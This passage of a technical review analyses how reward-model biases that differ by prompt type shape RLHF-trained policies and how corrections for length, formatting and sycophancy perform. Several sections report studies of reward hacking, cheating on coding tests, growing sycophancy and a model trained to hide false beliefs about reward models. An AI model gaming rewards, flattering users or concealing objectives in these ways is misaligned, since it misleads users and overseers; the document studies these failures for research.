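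The same limit applies to the prompts in an audit. If a type of request makes up 0.1% of what users ask, a random sample of 512 prompts has a 60% chance of containing none. A sample of 3,000 would contain at least one about 95% of the time, but one prompt is not enough to measure an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point when $\sigma=2$, the auditor would need about 31 such prompts, which means drawing about 31,000 at random.

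Honest splitting doesn't help find groups missing from the prompt pool, because both halves come from that pool. Wang and colleagues' final test used new prompts, but on the same topics as the search. None of their 20 topics involves a long conversation or a language other than English, so their results can't show what Skywork-V2-8B rewards in those cases. An auditor can also miss groups that are in the pool. If the auditor records only the topic of each prompt, no tree or forest can discover that an attribute's effect depends on whether the user is a beginner.

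Writing prompts for a rare group takes much less work than finding them in a random sample. Wang and colleagues chose synthetic prompts partly because they had found it hard to extract coherent, varied topics from public chat logs. But synthetic prompts may not resemble what real users write, and someone still has to think of the topic. Auditors can look for missing topics by comparing the audit's topics with the prompts the policy will train on, then write new audit prompts for any type that appears only in training.

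## What optimisation does with effects that differ by prompt

Users see an over-rewarded attribute when a language model learns to produce it. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the model can learn to use lists for one kind of prompt and avoid them for another, whatever their average effect on reward.

### From reward to the rate of an attribute

The standard training objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. If the policy could set the probability of every response freely on every prompt, the objective would have an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities on each prompt adding up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so every response satisfies

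$$R(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda = 0$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The prompt's arbitrary constant disappears into $Z(x)$. For two responses to one prompt, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, a change of $\Delta r$ in the gap between their rewards multiplies the odds of one over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

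An attribute needs one more step, because many different responses share it. Let $a$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be everything else in the response. Assume that the attribute adds the same amount $\tau(v)$ to the reward of every response to prompts of type $v$, so that $R = R_0(x,s) + a\,\tau(v)$. Assume also that the reference policy uses the attribute with probability $p$, whatever the rest of the response contains. The optimal policy's total probabilities with and without the attribute are then

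$$\frac{p\,e^{\tau(v)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\sum_s \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)\,e^{R_0(x,s)/\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p}{Z(x)}\sum_s \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)\,e^{R_0(x,s)/\beta}$$

The sums are identical, so they cancel in the ratio. If $p^*$ is the optimal policy's probability of using the attribute,

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\tau(v)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of using the attribute rise by the conditional effect divided by $\beta$. The average effect doesn't appear in the formula.

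### Lists in the 1,000-prompt example

In the earlier example, a list raises the reward by 2.0 points on 100 how-to requests and lowers it by 0.2 points on 900 other prompts. Suppose the reference policy uses lists in 30% of its responses to both types, so the odds of a list are 0.43. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies these odds by $e^{2.0}=7.4$ on how-to requests and by $e^{-0.2}=0.82$ on the other prompts.

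| | How-to requests | Other prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% | 30.0% |
| $\beta=2$ | 54% | 28% | 30.5% |
| $\beta=1$ | 76% | 26% | 31.0% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 96% | 22% | 29.7% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 100% | 5% | 14.9% |

With $\beta=1$, a developer who counted lists in 1,000 responses would expect about 300 before training and 310 after it. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, so the developer would probably not notice a change, even though the policy now uses lists in three quarters of its how-to answers. Developers would miss this result if they monitored only the overall rate of lists, and would have missed its cause if they had audited only the average effect of 0.02.

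The average effect can predict the wrong direction of change. It is positive, but lists become rarer overall when $\beta$ is 0.5 or less. At these values, nearly every how-to answer already has a list, so the rate on how-to prompts can hardly rise, while the rate on the other 900 prompts keeps falling as $\beta$ decreases.

The size of the shift also depends on the scale of the scores. As *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Some developers also reset the reference policy to the current policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of full optimisation with such resets have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/k$. Two rounds with $\beta=1$ would therefore put lists in 96% of how-to answers.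 In the paper's experiments, however, resets gave better responses than a lower $\beta$ did, so the shared optimum doesn't fully describe what happens during training.

### When the assumptions fail

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact result that needs neither assumption. Let $m_1$ be the mean of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses to a prompt that have the attribute, and $m_0$ the mean over those that don't. In log-odds, their result is

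$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Under the two assumptions, the last term is $\tau(v)/\beta$. Otherwise it can differ from that even in sign.

An attribute can become more common even if it lowers reward on average, because its effect may vary between responses. Suppose a list lowers the reward by 0.5 points in 90% of the responses to a prompt and raises it by 3 points in the other 10%, regardless of how well they score otherwise. The mean effect is −0.15. With $\beta=10$, the rate of lists falls from 30% to 29.8%. Under stronger optimisation, with $\beta=1$, it rises to 52%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few responses that gain 3 points. Shapira and colleagues warn more generally that a small number of responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation becomes stronger.

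The other assumption fails when the attribute tends to accompany good or bad answers. When optimisation is weak, the attribute becomes more common on a prompt if the policy's responses with it have a higher mean reward than its responses without it, and less common if they have a lower one. Auditors avoid this comparison of labelled responses because it is confounded, but it is the right one for predicting what a policy will do.

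Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a small language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. They then used four outside reward models for best-of-n selection. When two answers had similar content, all four gave a higher score to the one without the keyword. But the language model's answers with the keyword were better, so they scored higher overall, and selection made the keyword more common with all four reward models. An auditor comparing rewritten pairs would have correctly found that the keyword lowered the score, but wrongly predicted that selection would make it rarer.

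Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and many developers use a very small $\beta$ or none. The formula therefore predicts which groups will change, and in which direction, better than it predicts exact rates. GRPO complicates it further by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which acts roughly like using a different $\beta$ on every prompt.

### Best-of-n selection

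Best-of-n selection has no $\beta$, and only the order of the scores matters. Let $U$ be the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than a given response. Shapira and colleagues prove that selection changes the rate of the attribute by

$$p_n - p = n\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\,U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

The attribute becomes more common if it is over-represented among the top-scoring responses. In the extreme case, a list always beats no list. The selected response then lacks a list only if all $n$ candidates do, so $p_n = 1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=30\%$ and $n=4$, $p_n$ is 76%. If a list always loses, $p_n$ is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%.

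Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the change differs between prompts. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-$n$ to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As $n$ grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

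This is the most direct evidence here that opposite conditional effects push a system in opposite directions. The measured gaps came from a different language model's responses, so they carried over between models. However, responses written to agree and to disagree can also differ in other ways, so the gaps aren't purely effects of agreement.

### Exploitable subgroups

A conditional effect leads to a harmful habit only in an exploitable subgroup, which meets three conditions:

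1. The reward model favours the attribute on these prompts.
2. The reference effect is zero or negative.
3. The policy produces the attribute often enough for training to reinforce it.

Three of the attributes that Wang and colleagues measured on Skywork-V2-8B show how each condition works.

| Attribute and prompts | Effect on reward | Reference effect | Does a policy produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
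| Lists in how-to guides | +2.30 | Probably positive | Often |
| Triple spacing on political questions | +1.39 | Negative, by the judge's choices | Almost never |
| False details about made-up events | +2.52 | Negative, by the judge's choices | Often |

Lists in how-to guides fail the second condition if readers want them, as they probably do. The policy may still end up using too many, but most readers will like the change. Triple spacing fails the third condition because language models rarely write that way. Only the false details meet all three conditions, since language models readily invent facts about events that never happened.

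The third condition is easy to overlook because a rewriter can add any attribute to a response, including one that the policy would never use. Suppose the policy puts triple spaces in one response per million. An effect of 1.39 raises the rate to four per million with $\beta=1$ and, according to the formula, to just over half of all responses with $\beta=0.1$. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy has sampled, and 100,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including at least one with triple spaces. Best-of-n is similarly limited because it can multiply the rate of an attribute by at most $n$.

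Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing this condition on its own. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. A judge model scored each response for quality, and a response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. The bonus was the same on both datasets, so only the policy's responses and the quality scores could make the outcome differ.

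| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Output format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The table shows when the policy began to exploit each bonus. It learned to add blessings to health answers within 68 steps but never to instruction-following answers. It learned to use the output format in instruction-following answers but not in health answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that each feature was too rare in the dataset where the policy failed to exploit it, and that longer training might have changed the result.

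Qwen3-4B produced blessings 98.7% of the time when asked directly, so ability wasn't the obstacle. To check the third condition, an auditor should therefore count how often the policy uses the attribute without being asked on the prompts in question, rather than test whether it can do so on request.

Among the six settings where the policy exploited the bonus, exploitation also began earlier when the feature tended to accompany good answers at the start of training. On health questions, for example, the odds of a blessing were about equal in good and poor answers, while the odds of self-praise in good answers were only 0.57 times those in poor ones. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the exact formula, in which an attribute's rate is affected by the other attributes that occur with it.

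However, an attribute that is rare before training can still become common. In one training run in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), none of the first 400 sampled responses had a certain faulty format, but 391 of the last 400 did. The judge didn't penalise the format, and the reward didn't rise as the format spread, so a policy can drift towards an attribute that the reward model doesn't favour. A developer who checks for rare attributes only before training would miss this change.

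### Drift in trained policies

Few available experiments track how often one attribute appears for each type of prompt while a policy trains against a real reward model. Demir and colleagues come close, using pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Standard reinforcement learning improved the responses overall but widened the differences in quality between responses to the two versions of a prompt. This fits the own-prompt bonus they found in the reward model.

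In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers averaged about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on finance questions at the start of training. By the end, both averages were near 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. Length grew more on legal questions, but the limit cut off 35% to 96% of responses, so the final averages can't show where the reward for length was stronger. Training had no effective KL penalty to restrain the growth in length.

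The best-known model with many narrow habits comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). As Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diff Mining*, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained it to hide them. Teams of researchers had to discover the model's hidden objective, and not all of them succeeded. Many of the supposed preferences apply only to one language, topic or format:

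- Recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate.
- Hindi responses score lower if they use English loanwords.
- Responses that mention a chemical element score higher if they give its atomic number in parentheses.
- Spanish responses score higher if they contain a word for a colour.

The last of these belonged to a held-out test set. Kocher and colleagues studied an open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the trained model and the original on the same ordinary texts and recorded which words the trained model had come to favour next. Words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs stood out, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic". Colour words stood out when the texts were in Spanish or several languages, and a belief about writing probabilities as odds showed up on maths problems. Checking a model on only one kind of text can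 therefore miss some of its habits.

These results show that one model can learn dozens of separate, conditional preferences, including the one about Spanish colour words. They don't show how often it acts on them, because a model that assigns "chocolate" a higher probability in ordinary text may not add chocolate to a recipe. The biases also came from deliberate training on false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy would discover 52 real biases by optimising against a reward model.

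### Spillover between prompt types

One set of parameters produces the responses to all prompts, so training on how-to requests can change the answers to other questions. The formula does not include this effect because it treats each prompt as if it had its own policy.

Suppose in the 1,000-prompt example that the policy can't distinguish the 100 how-to requests from 100 requests for an explanation, where lists lower the reward by 0.2 points. It must use lists at the same rate on both, so that rate depends on the average of the two effects, 0.9. With $\beta=1$, the rate rises from 30% to 51% on all 200 prompts. The explanations gain lists even though lists lower their reward, and the how-to guides gain fewer lists than they would if the policy could distinguish the two kinds of request. The overall rate across the 1,000 prompts is again 31%. If the policy couldn't distinguish any of the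 prompts, the rate would depend only on the average effect of 0.02 and would be 30.4% on every prompt.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied spillover in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and learned to multiply single digits on 64 prompts. The reward program accepted the correct answer to each prompt and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Both accepted answers earned the same reward, so at the KL-regularised optimum their relative odds would stay as they were before training.

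When all prompts shared the model's parameters, the outcome of training depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each prompt accepted a different wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all 64 prompts accepted the same one. In a separate comparison with another optimiser, the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer did not affect the outcome when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

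Training on a prompt where an answer is rewarded tends to raise that answer's probability on other prompts, and training on a prompt where it is penalised tends to lower it, so spillover can suppress a habit as well as spread it. The balance also depends on how often the model already gives the answer on each prompt, because a prompt where the answer rarely appears has little influence. For example, the 900 prompts where lists are penalised would do less to limit their spread if the policy rarely used lists there at the start. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the final direction also varied with the learning rate, so even in this tiny model the number of prompts where an answer is rewarded doesn't alone determine the outcome.

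Larger models show spillover between tasks that look different. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models learned to cheat on one programming task and were then tested on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of cheating on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% after fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a policy to exploit reward models in one domain at a time. Training it to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although that training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. An audit that measured only the rewarded attribute would miss these changes.

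A habit that appears on new prompts doesn't always come from spillover in the policy. Before preference training, Hahm and colleagues' model mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing "can you" and in 11.8% of its other answers. They then trained a reward model on comparisons of the original model's answers and optimised the policy against it. On a general sample of prompts, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%, so the keyword must have spread far beyond prompts containing "can you".

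But their reward model itself scored answers with the keyword 0.61 points higher on average than answers with otherwise similar content. With $\beta=0.1$, the per-prompt formula would give a rate of 99% for a uniform effect of that size, without any spillover in the policy. The preference may instead have spread when the reward model learned from the comparisons, since a reward model shares parameters across prompts too. To tell which happened, an auditor can score rewritten pairs on the prompts where the habit newly appeared. If the reward model doesn't favour the attribute there, and the attribute doesn't accompany better answers, the habit probably spread through the policy.

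## Corrections that apply everywhere and corrections that vary

Training responds to an attribute's effect on each type of prompt, but the simplest corrections are the same for every prompt. Suppose a developer subtracts a fixed number of points from every response that contains a list. The table shows the effect of this in the 1,000-prompt example, and how often a policy would then use lists if it started by using them in 30% of responses and trained with $\beta=1$.

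| Points subtracted | Effect on how-to requests | Effect on other prompts | Lists in how-to answers | Lists in other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.00 | −0.20 | 76% | 26% |
| 0.02, the average effect | +1.98 | −0.22 | 76% | 26% |
| 2.0, the how-to effect | 0 | −2.20 | 30% | 5% |

Subtracting the average effect makes the new average exactly zero but barely changes the trained policy. Subtracting the effect on how-to prompts instead fixes the problem on those 100 prompts but creates a larger one on the other 900.

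In general, subtracting $c$ everywhere leaves a group with an effect of $\tau(v)-c$. If the attribute ought to have some effect, the target is the excess effect, and the error left in each group is $\text{excess}(v)-c$. With groups weighted by their share $w_v$, the mean squared error is

$$\sum_v w_v\,\big(\text{excess}(v)-c\big)^2 = \big(\overline{\text{excess}}-c\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\text{excess}(v)\big)$$

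The best single correction is the mean excess, which removes the first term. No constant can reduce the second.

A single correction works well if the excess is similar everywhere, even if the effects differ. In the earlier example with invented readers, lists had effects of 2.30 on how-to prompts and 0.02 on mixed prompts, but the excess was 0.57 and 0.43. Subtracting 0.5 everywhere would leave errors of +0.07 and −0.07. Removing the whole effect on each set would leave larger errors of −1.73 and +0.41. The how-to error is negative because readers of how-to guides want the lists, so part of the effect should have been kept.

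### Subtracting the usual score for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length after the reward model has scored the responses. They assume that the score is a sound reward $R^*$ plus a bias that depends only on the number of characters $|y|$:

$$R(x,y) = R^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

The method estimates $b$ at a given length by averaging the scores of responses of about that length, or by fitting a local regression that gives more weight to the closest lengths. It then subtracts the estimate from each score. It needs no human labels and can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. The correction can vary nonlinearly with length, but at a given length it is the same for every prompt.

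The method also assumes that the average $R^*$ is the same at every response length. If longer how-to guides really are better, the method removes the preference for them as well.

On RewardBench, local regression combined with a fixed penalty per character raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. Four of the models got worse, by about a point at most. Each score is an average over four categories of prompt, so the 3.11-point gain doesn't show in which categories accuracy rose.

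*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the same local regression on RM-Bench, where the right answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones. The table shows the results for FsfairX, a reward model from 2024. The last row is the paper's own method.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
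|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Replacing selected neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Local regression did not change FsfairX's average accuracy, but Easy accuracy fell by 29 points and Hard accuracy rose by 30. FsfairX had been more accurate when the right answer had the richer style, but after the correction it was more accurate when the right answer was plainer. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this reversal.

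Another weakness is that the regression pools responses to different prompts, whose average scores can differ. Suppose length doesn't affect the reward on any prompt, but answers to essay questions score 3 and answers to factual questions score 1. If essays make up 20% of the 200-word answers and 60% of the 300-word answers, the average score rises from 1.4 to 2.2 between those lengths. The correction then lowers the score of a 300-word answer by 0.8 points relative to a 200-word answer to the same question, creating a bias against length where there was none.

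Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They sampled 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts and applied Huang and colleagues' method to five reward models. Across all responses, the mean absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the models switched from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. Best-of-n selection and GRPO only compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for them. On school maths questions, best-of-64 accuracy fell slightly, from 62.1% to 61.2%.

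### Removing a direction from the representation

In most reward models, the final layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of internal features, $R = w\cdot h + b$. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in $h$ that corresponds to an attribute. They average $h$ over responses with the attribute, subtract the average over responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. If $p$ is this direction, the corrected representation is

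$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

What does this do to an individual effect? Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in $h$ when the attribute is added to response $i$, so that $\tau_i = w\cdot\Delta_i$. If $p$ comes from such pairs, it points along their mean change $\bar\Delta$, and $w\cdot\bar\Delta$ is the average effect. The corrected effect is then

$$\tau_i' = \tau_i - \bar\tau\;\frac{\bar\Delta\cdot\Delta_i}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2}$$

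The fraction measures how far the attribute moves this response in the typical direction, and it averages 1. Removing a direction therefore subtracts the average effect, scaled for each response. In the 1,000-prompt example, the average effect is 0.02 points. Even if lists moved how-to answers five times as far as the average response, the correction would be only 0.1 points out of 2.0.

The method works well when a bias has the same sign nearly everywhere. Fein and colleagues built a length direction from concise and verbose correct solutions to school maths problems. Before the correction, expanding a correct solution lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25.0 points and raised the older DeBERTa model's by 34.2 points. The correction cut these effects to 6.4 and 0.8 points. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's loss was smaller to begin with and changed little, from 7.5 to 5.5 points. Average accuracy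 on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

But the same length direction did not work in every context. Fein and colleagues built a separate one for open-ended prompts, using the longest and shortest responses to 293 of them. It reduced the mean correlation between reward and length within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. According to a judge whose verdicts were adjusted for length, it also improved the selected responses for four of the five models but made them worse for the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B.

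A uniform correction also reduced the penalty on hedging, and did so more for wrong answers than for right ones. On PlausibleQA, it cut the share of wrong answers for which Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the direct form higher from 91.7% to 24.0%. For right answers that the model ranked first, the share fell only from 98.8% to 74.3%. As before, part of that gap comes from how the right answers were selected. Still, the correction seems to have removed a penalty on hedging that applied to all answers, while leaving the model some ability to reward confidence in right answers.

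Sycophancy was hard to correct. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and removed the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B's rate of agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its agreement with right suggestions, on questions it had got wrong by itself, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. A linear classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the models' representations, so there was no obvious direction whose removal would eliminate one without affecting the other.

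Fein and colleagues also list a preference for the writing style of particular language models among the biases that resist correction. The evidence for this is weaker, because removing a single direction reduced a classifier's ability to detect style to near chance in four of the five reward models.

Using more directions may help. *HARVE* (2026) removes several at once by editing only the weights $w$, so the edit is still the same for every prompt. Across eight reward models, removing the whole set worked better than removing only the directions for style or only those for one category of fault.

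Shinoda and colleagues apply their correction deeper in the network. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most with one of five features (length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt) and fix each neuron at its median value. As the table above shows, this avoided the large loss on Easy comparisons, but for FsfairX it did not improve accuracy on Hard ones. Another model, GRM-2B, gained 1.9 points on Hard and lost 0.5 on Easy. The method did not work for paragraph breaks, as accuracy fell slightly in both models on pairs where the better response had fewer of them.

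### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, describe ALBM, a reward model that can value length differently on every prompt. It calculates three numbers from a shared language model: a quality score $q$, a length score $\ell$ and a weight $g$ that depends only on the prompt. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

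Training pushes the correlation between $q$ and token count towards zero and the correlation between $\ell$ and token count up. If a longer answer raises $\ell$ by 1 point, it gains $g(x)$ points of reward, which may be a lot for a request for an explanation and little for a request for a single fact. A policy can't raise $g$ by writing differently, since $g$ doesn't depend on the response.

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two uniform corrections. All were based on Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023. One correction balances the training pairs so that longer answers win as often as shorter ones. The other, ODIN, learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score.

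| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors when the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced training pairs | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues report results by subgroup, which most work on corrections does not, but they group pairs by which answer people chose rather than by type of prompt. They call a pair "length-neutral" if people chose the shorter answer and "length-sensitive" if they chose the longer one. Any model that favours length will do badly on the first group and well on the second, whether or not it can tell which prompts call for detail. The error rates imply that the longer answer won about 59% of the time, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have matched the balanced model and beaten ODIN.

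Bu and colleagues tested variation across prompts more directly, using four Reddit forums, including ones on baking and legal advice. They lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then reversed the edits, and measured how much accuracy changed. ALBM's dependence on length followed the forums' correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did. But that correlation is confounded because it comes from existing answers, and the test covered only four forums.

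The policies trained with these reward models show a similar pattern. The ODIN policy was compared with a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. It won 30% and lost 22% of comparisons on length-neutral data, but won 26% and lost 40% on length-sensitive data. The ALBM policy won more often than it lost on both kinds of data.

This is only partial evidence that varying the weight helped, because ALBM differs from ODIN both in keeping a length term and in letting its weight depend on the prompt. Bu and colleagues did not test a version with one fixed weight for all prompts, which might have done as well. Across five combinations of base model and dataset, ALBM was always more accurate than both uniform corrections, but more accurate than the ordinary reward model only twice. In a later comparison, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025)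 reports that its own method had the lowest correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, at 0.468, so ALBM's was higher. That correlation pools all prompts, so it can't show how much of the remaining preference for length was warranted.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, varies the correction between datasets. It first prepares an edit to the weights $w$ for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Each edit is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on a general set of preferences by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies the edit for the top-ranked attribute, and another combines up to four edits.

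The program doesn't require data on which responses people preferred, so it selects attributes with a large influence on reward rather than those with a large excess. On a dataset of how-to requests, it might well remove a preference for lists even though readers share that preference.

The combined version raised mean accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, 18.0 on pairs drawn from votes by chatbot users, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, a test of seven superficial biases. Liu and colleagues also applied a fixed edit to all three datasets to test whether adapting to the dataset mattered.

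| Edit | RM-Bench Hard | Chatbot votes | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy edit everywhere | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Best edit on the general data, everywhere | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| One edit chosen for each dataset | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| Up to four edits chosen for each dataset | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

The second and third rows can be compared fairly because each uses a single edit. Choosing the edit by dataset helped all five models on JudgeBiasBench, where the program made a separate choice for each of the seven biases. On the chatbot votes it helped three models and hurt two. On RM-Bench it helped two and hurt three, and the fixed edit was slightly better on average. The fourth row has no fixed counterpart, and some of its advantage may come from using more edits.

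In the first two tests, the better response is always the plainer one. A correction that pushed a reward model too far towards short, plain answers would still score very well on both, just as local regression did on Hard comparisons. The limit of 2 points on the general data offers some protection against this, but Easy comparisons would have been a more direct check.

Liu and colleagues report the RM-Bench results by domain. The combined version gained 18.7 points in chat, 11.3 in code, 7.1 in maths and 5.1 in safety. A few figures for individual models fell slightly, such as InternLM2-7B's accuracy in maths, which went from 66.8% to 65.9%. Maths problems and chat requests in the same dataset received the same edit, so these differences come from applying a uniform correction to different kinds of prompt.

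They also trained two small language models with GRPO on RM-Mistral-7B's scores. After training on the edited scores, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 for the original scores, and a judge model rated them slightly higher. Llama-3.2-3B's answers also became shorter, with no change in quality. These are averages over 100 prompts, with no breakdown by type.

### The case for one correction

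None of these studies compares a correction fitted to each type of prompt with an equally careful uniform one, but it makes sense to try the uniform one first. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests on RM-Bench, the crudest method, a penalty of 0.001 points per character, had the highest average of the three corrections for both reward models. It reduced FsfairX's preference for rich style without reversing it. But the size of the penalty has to suit the model. Huang and colleagues found that the same 0.001 penalty had no useful effect on Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores are on a different scale.

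A uniform correction also requires fewer estimates. With 17 attributes and 20 topics, a developer needs 17 numbers for uniform corrections and 340 for separate corrections for each topic. Huang and colleagues needed only a few hundred scored responses, and their method changed few rankings in models that already had little length bias. Shinoda and colleagues, by contrast, used 500 examples to search for the best combination of neurons for five features, and they acknowledge that this could lead to overfitting.

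Some of a reward model's preferences are warranted, which is another reason to keep corrections small. A small uniform correction preserves the differences between groups, including warranted ones, but a strong uniform correction can remove useful information. When Fein and colleagues completely removed the confidence directions from Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and whether it ranked the right answer first fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing them at half strength left the correlation at 0.35.

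Whether separate corrections are worthwhile depends on how much the excess varies between groups relative to the auditor's measurement error. Suppose there are 20 equal groups, each with 50 rewritten pairs and 100 human judgments. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 2, each group's effect has a standard error of 0.28. The reference effect has a standard error of 0.2, so the standard error of the excess is about 0.35. The table gives the typical error left after correction when the true excess varies a little or a lot between groups. The larger amount of variation, 1.57, is the standard deviation of the triple-spacing effect across Wang and colleagues' twenty topics.

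| Correction | Excess varies by 0.2 | Excess varies by 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| One for all groups | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| A separate one for each group | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Separate, but shrunk towards the average | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Separate corrections for each group add more error through noise than they remove by reducing bias when the excess varies little between groups, but a single correction is nearly useless when the excess varies as much as it does for triple spacing. Shrinkage does at least as well as either approach in both cases. For a group with 10 rewritten pairs, the standard error would be 0.66, so an unshrunk correction for that group alone would help only if the group's excess differed from the average by more than 0.66.
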